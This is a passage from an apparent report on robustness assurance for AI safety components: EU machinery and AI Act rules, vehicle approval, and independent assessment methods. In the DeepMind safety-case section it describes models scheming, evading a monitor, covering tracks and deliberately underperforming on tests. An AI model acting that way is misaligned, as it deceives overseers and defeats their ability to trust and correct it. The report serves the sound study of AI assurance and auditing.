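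The wording fits the narrow reading better. One recital describes machinery that can learn to perform new actions and become more autonomous. IBF Solutions, a consultancy on EU product rules, quotes another passage, under which manufacturers must consider hazards arising during the machine's life from "an intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. A frozen model stops evolving before it is sold, so it would not create such hazards.

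The broad reading makes more sense for safety, because a network lacks a complete specification whether it is frozen or continues to learn. If it continues to learn after sale, its old test results also stop applying.

For person detectors, the dispute may matter less than it seems. The regulation has a second list of products, which includes protective devices that detect people. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), manufacturers of certain machinery products may assess their own products only if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published in August by a French body concerned with occupational risks, reports that harmonised standards on AI aren't yet available under the regulation. To avoid using a notified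 body, the manufacturer of a frozen detector would therefore have to make the difficult argument that existing standards, written with devices such as light curtains in mind, fully cover a neural network.

The Commission could settle the question in official guidance, and the law firm Baker McKenzie reported in November 2025 that this was due in 2026. The Commission can also revise the lists. According to the *MEG meeting minutes* (2025), from its expert group on machinery, member states had to send in accident data by July 2025 and must do so every five years, after which the Commission has a year to propose changes. That cycle is too slow for a technology that changes every few months, and accident data can reveal a danger only after people have been hurt.

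### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the most direct legal requirement for robustness. A high-risk AI system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout its life. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the developer measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, for instance by having a backup. It must also resist attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples. Article 15 covers both natural variation and deliberate attack, whereas SMIRK's developers could leave attacks out because their automotive standard did.

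The Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate. Article 9 requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. This prevents developers from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results. But they still propose the pass mark themselves, and an assessor who finds it too low can't cite a figure in the law.

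An AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the relevant product law requires third-party assessment. A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to reduce risks or if its failure would endanger people. The European Commission gives a camera system that detects people in a robot cell as an example of the first. Lane assistance is an example of the second, since its failure could steer the car into a collision, even if the manufacturer sells it as a convenience.

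Harmonised standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms a developer can test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for these standards, which are late. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, explains that the high-risk requirements would have taken effect before the standards were ready. IBF Solutions lists some published standards that it expects developers to use, but a published standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the EU lists it in its Official Journal.

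### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU responded by postponing the requirements through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A weak detector that is already on the market could therefore remain on sale for years.

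The Omnibus also changed how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation apply together. Under the original plan, both applied in full. Locherer and colleagues, writing before the change, describe a procedure in which the notified body would complete one of the three machinery routes and then make further checks under the AI Act, with access to the training data and the model if necessary. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the Act's product list, and only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in that section.

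The requirements are meant to continue to apply through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect Article 15 and the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can use those written for the AI Act and get the same presumption of conformity.

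Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves machinery without binding AI-specific rules for two years. Its example is a forklift whose automatic braking fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, and which keeps no record that would show why. EUROGIP partly answers the objection by noting that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full. The AI Act's rules for medical devices also don't apply until August 2028, so the decision to move machinery didn't cause the delay.

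Another risk of the move is that machinery will have no AI-specific rules to fall back on if the Commission finishes the delegated acts late or weakens them, whereas the AI Act will apply to medical devices automatically. Caroli reports that the European Parliament had wanted to take all such regulated products out of the Act. In the end only machinery moved, so its experience will show whether sector rules can give the same protection as the Act.

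For the products that remain, the EU also needs enough assessors. Notified bodies that apply for designation under the AI Act must specify the types of AI they are competent to assess, such as systems that process images and video. For 18 months from July 2026, the EU lets bodies already designated under the relevant product laws assess high-risk AI under certain conditions. This avoids a bottleneck, but some early assessments may come from organisations with much more experience of the product than of the AI.

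### Approval rules for automated driving

In Europe, a new type of car needs approval from a national authority before it goes on sale. The authority, or a technical service it appoints, carries out the assessment. ISO and UL standards can support the manufacturer's case but don't replace this approval.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It is binding in the countries that apply it and, unusually, sets pass marks for particular manoeuvres. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses its path at no more than 5 km/h. For vehicles that cut in, the regulation compares the system with a model of a careful driver who starts braking 0.75 seconds after perceiving the risk.

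These figures are easy to check but cover few situations. They leave out someone running across the road at more than 5 km/h, and a child hidden by a parked van before stepping out. Because track tests alone can't cover enough situations, the regulation also requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety work. A broader UN regulation on automated driving relies more heavily on such an audit, together with a safety case and monitoring in use.

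The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, which also contains the credibility rules for simulators, requires manufacturers to test a range of scenarios, justify the remaining risk and report on safety in operation. It lets the manufacturer set the acceptance criterion but suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars driving 12 hours a day would need more than four and a half years to reach that total, so nobody can demonstrate the figure by driving before approval. The authority has to rely on simulations, track tests and the quality of the manufacturer's argument.

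### Rules about process, judgements about sufficiency

| Instrument | Evidence of robustness | Does it set a number? | Who assesses | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Prescribed development and test methods | Only for random hardware failures | Independent assessor, possibly in-house | No |
| ISO 21448 | Analysis and tests of triggering conditions | No, the developer does | No outside assessor required | No |
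| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety argument, data checks and tests | No, the developer does | No outside assessor required | No |
| UL 4600 | Safety argument and indicators in use | No, the developer does | Independent assessor, possibly in-house | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Advice only | No | Nobody | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Statistical, formal and empirical tests | No | Not specified | No |
| EASA guidance and ARP6983/ED-324 | Learning assurance | Only for whole aircraft systems | Aviation authority | Only through certification |
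| Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment, test results and stated limitations | No | Notified body for self-evolving components | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Declared accuracy, resilience to errors and attacks | No, the developer does | Depends on the product law | From December 2027 or August 2028; for machinery, through its own regulation |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Track and road tests, audit | Yes, for particular manoeuvres | Approval authority or technical service | In countries that apply it |
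| EU automated-vehicle regulation | Scenario tests, risk justification, reports from use | Suggests one | Approval authority or technical service | Yes |

The main criticism of these standards and laws is that most prescribe a process but leave someone to judge whether the result is good enough. A developer can define requirements, document the data, run tests and write an argument as prescribed, and still have a detector that misses too many people. Two assessors could also reach opposite conclusions about the same evidence without either breaking a rule.

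Standards writers have good reason not to set a single acceptable miss rate. The acceptable rate depends on how often people are in danger, how badly they could be hurt and whether anything else would protect them. A detector that warns an attentive driver can be allowed to miss more people than one that is a worker's only protection from a robot arm, so a single figure would be too strict for the first and too lax for the second. Fixed pass marks also encourage manufacturers to focus on passing the test.

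This reasoning justifies letting the developer set the limit, but it doesn't justify omitting the statistics. A standard could require every developer to report how many independent demands the component faced, how many it failed, and the failure rate those results support at 95% confidence, without fixing the acceptable rate. It could also require the developer to state which field conditions the tests left out. Assessors would still have to decide whether the evidence was sufficient, but they would know how much of it there was.

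## How independent assessors weigh the evidence

Few standards or laws set a pass mark, so the assessor usually has to decide whether a developer has enough evidence. In an invented example, the maker of a driverless forklift wants approval for the camera system that stops the truck when someone is in its way. The maker claims that the truck fails to stop in time at most once in 10,000 encounters, and its file records 32,000 encounters without a failure. If all 32,000 count as valid evidence, they are enough to support the claim by the rule of three.

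### Working through a file

The assessor first establishes exactly what is being claimed. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, suggest a fixed form for claims: a named system, under stated assumptions and measured in a stated way, has a certain property over a stated set of scenarios, with a stated uncertainty. They think test results mislead people mainly when the developer leaves an assumption unstated and the reader fills in the most favourable one. A claim such as "The truck stops for people" invites readers to do this. After some questions, the maker narrows the claim to say that version 4.2 of the software stops one model of truck, moving at up to 2 metres per second in dry indoor warehouses, before it touches an adult in its path.

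Next, the assessor checks the evidence against the wording of the claim. Of the 32,000 encounters, 20,000 involved version 4.1 and another 4,000 took place in an open yard. The remaining 8,000 support a failure rate below about 1 in 2,700. The version 4.1 encounters don't count towards this claim unless the maker can show that the update changed nothing relevant.

The 8,000 encounters come from a test hall and a working warehouse, but the two sets of results are not fully independent, because the same program determined in both places whether the truck had stopped in time. Suppose that, if the program works, an unsafe truck would pass the tests in each place 10% of the time, and a safe truck would always pass. Two independent passes would then multiply the odds that the truck is safe by 100. If there is a 5% chance that the program marks every late stop as on time, an unsafe truck would pass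 both sets of tests with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1², or about 6%, and the two passes would multiply the odds by only about 17. Testing at more sites with the same program could never raise this multiplier above 20.

The faulty program is an example of a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference between them. An accident report from a customer would be a defeater for the claim. If everyone in the tests wore a high-visibility vest, that would be a defeater for the inference, because even accurate records would not support a claim about delivery drivers in dark coats. The maker can answer a defeater with new evidence or by narrowing the claim. Otherwise it becomes a residual doubt, and somebody has to estimate the risk and take responsibility for accepting it.

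The assessor can then combine the most serious defeaters into a counter-case, a structured argument that the file doesn't justify its conclusion. For the forklift, the counter-case might be that everyone in the tests wore a vest and knew a truck was coming, whereas visitors do neither, so the record provides little evidence about visitors. A counter-case doesn't have to show that the truck is dangerous. It is more useful than a list of complaints because the maker can see which answer would defeat it.

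The assessor can accept the claim, restrict the truck's use or ask for more evidence. Allowing the truck only where everyone wears a vest is reasonable if a locked gate keeps out anyone without one, but not if the only protection is an instruction in the manual. An assessor who asks for more evidence should specify what would be enough, such as 22,000 further clean encounters with version 4.2, some of them with people who aren't wearing vests. Any approval should state which changes, such as a new software version, would end it.

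### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, makes this search for doubts part of the safety argument. The developer sets out the positive case, records the doubts about it (called defeaters) and the answers to them, and then assesses any doubts that remain. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion.

Each step in the argument needs its own justification. For a common step, developers can reuse a "theory" if they show that its conditions hold in the new case. A theory is a self-contained account of why a method of assurance works.

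Assessors weigh each result by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false, much as Kaur did for red-team tests. The main weakness of Assurance 2.0 is that people still have to think of the doubts, or defeaters, and judge which ones are credible, so an unimaginative assessor could miss every defeater in a bad file.

### The weakest-link rule

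An assessor also needs a way to combine different kinds of evidence. Singh and colleagues propose a rule for simulators and other controlled test environments. They grade the evidence on separate dimensions, such as the realism of the sensors or how well results carry over to real use, as strong, moderate, weak or absent. The grade for a claim D is the lowest grade among the dimensions it can't do without:

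E(D) = the minimum of e(d) over all d in Rel(D)

Here e(d) is the grade for dimension d, and Rel(D) is the set of dimensions whose failure alone would invalidate the claim. Unclear evidence on a necessary dimension counts as absent. Singh and colleagues apply the rule to three claims that people might draw from good test results.

| Claim | Strong evidence | Weakest necessary evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
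| Driving software that does well in the CARLA simulator is ready for city streets | Control over the scenarios | Timing, and transfer to real roads | Weak |
| An attack detector that works on a test water plant will protect a real one | Six dimensions, including real physical consequences of attacks | Range of attacks, and transfer to other plants | Weak |
| An AI agent that completes tasks with imitation tools can safely use real accounts | Detailed, repeatable records | Consequences in real accounts | Absent |

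Under this rule, more success in CARLA can't raise the first grade, because the developer lacks evidence that the results carry over to roads. The water plant, by contrast, has real controllers, pumps and sensors, but this doesn't show that the detector would recognise a new attack on a different plant.

An analyst could get a better grade by leaving a weak dimension out of Rel(D). To this objection, Singh and colleagues reply that safety standards should determine the set where they can. For a road vehicle, they read ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as requiring realism, coverage of scenarios and transfer to the road. No such standard exists yet for AI agents, and they accept that grades for agents are easier to dispute.

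The lowest grade among a claim's assumptions seems better treated as a ceiling on the claim's overall grade than as a conservative lower bound, as it has been called. If a claim depends on five assumptions and each has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. Developers of an earlier method for judging simulations considered combining their scores by taking the lowest, but chose to report them separately. An assessor can do both by listing every grade and using the lowest as a limit on what to accept.

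### A worked assessment: Google DeepMind's safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind said a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, the ability to work out facts about its own circumstances and use them. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both and concluded that the model fell short.

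*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) assesses this argument using Assurance 2.0. The review team included Bloomfield, so the review isn't a neutral test of the method. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They worked from DeepMind's paper, its published safety framework and the document that accompanied the model's release. They had no hazard log or description of the deployed system, and don't know whether DeepMind has either.

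The reviewers' first problem was that the claim was unclear. The model "could not" cause severe harm according to DeepMind's diagram, but was "almost certainly incapable" of it according to the paper's summary. The paper didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, such as losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths. They also couldn't tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with tools and memory. This affects how well the evidence supports the claim, because the tests mainly covered the model alone.

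The reviewers then judged how strongly the test results supported each claim.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the ability that real scheming would need | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on those tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
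| The model fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

A conclusion can't get a higher grade than its weakest supporting claim, but it can get a lower one. For the stealth results, both supporting claims got "moderate" but the conclusion got "weak", because the model might be stealthier when connected to other tools and systems than it was in the tests.

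The reviewers also counted the 11 awareness tests as only about three distinct tests, because nine of them required the model to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model that understood its situation could still fail these tests by giving up early or using its tools badly. The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tests very informative. In one the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get past a monitor.

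DeepMind gave almost no evidence for one premise, that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. It labelled the support "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning. Their counter-example was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 even though nobody was trying to hide anything.

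The main objection is that the tests can't justify a claim that a dangerous ability is absent. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, and DeepMind offered no argument to rule this out. The reviewers list among their findings the lack of a "proof" that this didn't happen. That standard is too high, since no set of tests could provide such a proof. It would be fairer to ask what the developer did to bring out the model's full ability and whether those methods work on a model known to be holding back.

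DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft. In its original paper, it had already conceded several of the points, including that the tests might be too specific and that it had very few human results for comparison. It still expected the argument to hold in the near future, but didn't estimate the risk from these doubts or explain why that risk was acceptable.

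Barrett and colleagues held the paper to the standard for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. If it was only a research paper, some of the criticism is too harsh. They also say the paper's gaps reflect the state of the whole field. The finding about the repeated awareness tests holds either way, and the reviewers needed only published material to reach it.

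### Nimrod: an assessment that failed

On 2 September 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed and reached a hot-air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

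BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct was among them. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the ministry the impression that it had completed the work properly. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

The ministry's project team had hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as its independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent an inadequately briefed employee to a key meeting, and signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team hadn't read the reports carefully. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

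An assessor could have found the gap just by counting the open entries in the hazard log, which showed that the work was unfinished. QinetiQ's client was the project team rather than the manufacturer, BAE Systems, but the team was itself responsible for the safety case and wanted it finished. Independence from the manufacturer therefore wasn't enough to prevent the failure.

### Do safety cases encourage bias?

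Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She thinks they should instead try to show that it is unsafe.

Defenders of safety cases mostly accept the danger and change the method. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. Assurance 2.0 requires developers to record defeaters. Barrett and colleagues deliberately adopted Leveson's attitude when they reviewed DeepMind's argument. They also recommend that assessors list hazards themselves before reading the developer's list, so that the developer's choices don't limit what they think of.

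These changes are sensible, but little evidence shows how much bias they remove. A developer could fill the defeater list with easy objections and answer them all. An assessor determined to find fault could find grounds to reject any file, because every file contains some doubt. Agreeing beforehand which doubts would change the decision should help with both problems.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that AI can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody understands, so writing a good one no longer shows that its authors understood the system. They suggest testing whether the person making the decision can explain the argument, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They have drafted such tests but not yet tried them on decision-makers. Even a crude test, such as asking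 which hazards were still open, might have stopped the Nimrod sign-off.

### How much the assessor can see

A reader of published documents can spot a claim that goes beyond its evidence, but usually can't check whether the evidence is accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for companies that develop the most capable AI models. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and has to take less on trust.

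| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Usually a few weeks with several versions of the model, and some internal information | Differences between the documents and actual practice |
| 2. Moderate | Months of work, partial access to the model's internals, test logs, full safety cases and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
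| 3. High | Several years of monitoring, full access to the models and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

The DeepMind review falls below the first level because the reviewers had almost no non-public information. For claims about robustness, the step to the second level matters most, because auditors at that level repeat some of the company's tests, which can expose selective reporting, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered the third very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible at the time.

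Greater access doesn't help if the auditor examines the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about one system but misleading about the company, for example if the company's own staff use a riskier version. A changed filter or a new tool can also make a correct finding outdated within days. They want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

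*Third-Party Assessments* (2025) comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are the AI developers that would be assessed. It describes three uses for outsiders: they can check the developer's work, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Only the first two are independent checks on a safety claim, because an expert who helps design the developer's tests is contributing to work that someone else needs to assess.

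Repeating the developer's tests and designing new ones reveal different problems. The Frontier Model Forum reports that repeating a test often exposes mistakes in the code, biased scoring or results that change with small differences in wording. But an exact repeat misses whatever the original missed. If none of the stealth tests cover what a model can do with extra tools, assessors need to choose their own tests to find out.

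The two reports disagree most about who controls access. The Forum wants developers to provide only the minimum necessary information and says the developer chooses the timing and depth of an assessment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria, widen the inquiry when they find something, and draw adverse conclusions if a company withholds information without good reason. Both sides have a stake in the outcome. The Forum's members would bear the cost and the embarrassment, while several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments.

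Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a leaked model or a detailed description of its safeguards could help attackers. But assessors can work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, as advisers do during company takeovers, so the risk of leaks is a better reason to control how they see the evidence than to withhold it. If a developer withholds evidence, the assessor should narrow the claim to what the remaining evidence supports.

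### Who pays, and who is qualified

The company under assessment often pays the assessor. Making the fee independent of the result helps, but an assessor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. In AI, the assessor may also fear losing access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop huge frauds, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

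Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay for audits instead of the developers being audited. Insurers are promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, although they may care little about harms that their policies exclude. The paper found little evidence on how well any of these arrangements work and doesn't recommend one. It does recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they assess, and that auditing firms avoid relying on any single client for much of their income. Other professions often limit this to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, which would be hard to meet with so few AI developers to audit.

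Qualified people are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimated that, at the end of 2025, only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessment of the most capable models. They put the cost of a first-level audit very roughly at $300,000 to $600,000, and of a second-level audit at $1 million or more. A single audit may need specialists in security, biology and statistics. Brundage and colleagues propose that one lead auditor hire the specialists and remain responsible for the conclusion, which would avoid the kind of confusion over roles that occurred in the Nimrod case.

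They also propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to inspect their work, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors. The new body could give two teams the same evidence and see whether they reach similar conclusions. Agreement wouldn't prove that both were right, since they might share the same training and blind spots. Giving them files with planted flaws would test their competence more directly.

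### One simulator and one track

Suppose the developer of a driverless shuttle bus gives an assessor 30,000 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 300 runs on a test track, all without a collision. If the assessor counts every run, the simulations support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 and the track runs support one below 1 in 100.

The assessor should first ask whether the 30,000 simulator runs and the 300 track runs used the software that the bus will carry, and then how the developer built the simulator. If engineers set the simulated tyre grip from measurements on the same track, the simulator will match the track even if both are a poor guide to a wet street. The simulator may also have given the software the exact position of every pedestrian. In that case, only the track runs are evidence that the camera would detect anyone.

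The number of distinct situations matters too. If the developer made 100 slight variations of each of 300 scenarios, and all the variations of a scenario end the same way, the 30,000 runs count as only 300. The assessor should also ask whether the tests could have revealed a failure. One check is to install a version of the software that ignores crouching people. If the bus still passes every test, the tests provide no evidence that it can handle crouching people. The assessor should also ask how the developer chose the track runs, because repeating cases that the bus only just passed in simulation is a much harder test than repeating easy ones.

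If the answers to most of these questions are bad, the developer has evidence for a limit of about 1 in 100, for a dummy like the one used on the track, in the same weather. The assessor might allow a trial in that weather at walking pace, with an attendant who can brake. The assessor might also ask for tests on a wet track and camera recordings from the intended route. If the answers are good, the simulated runs can support a much stricter limit on how often the bus fails to brake in time once it has detected someone. The developer would still need the recordings to show how often the bus detects people.
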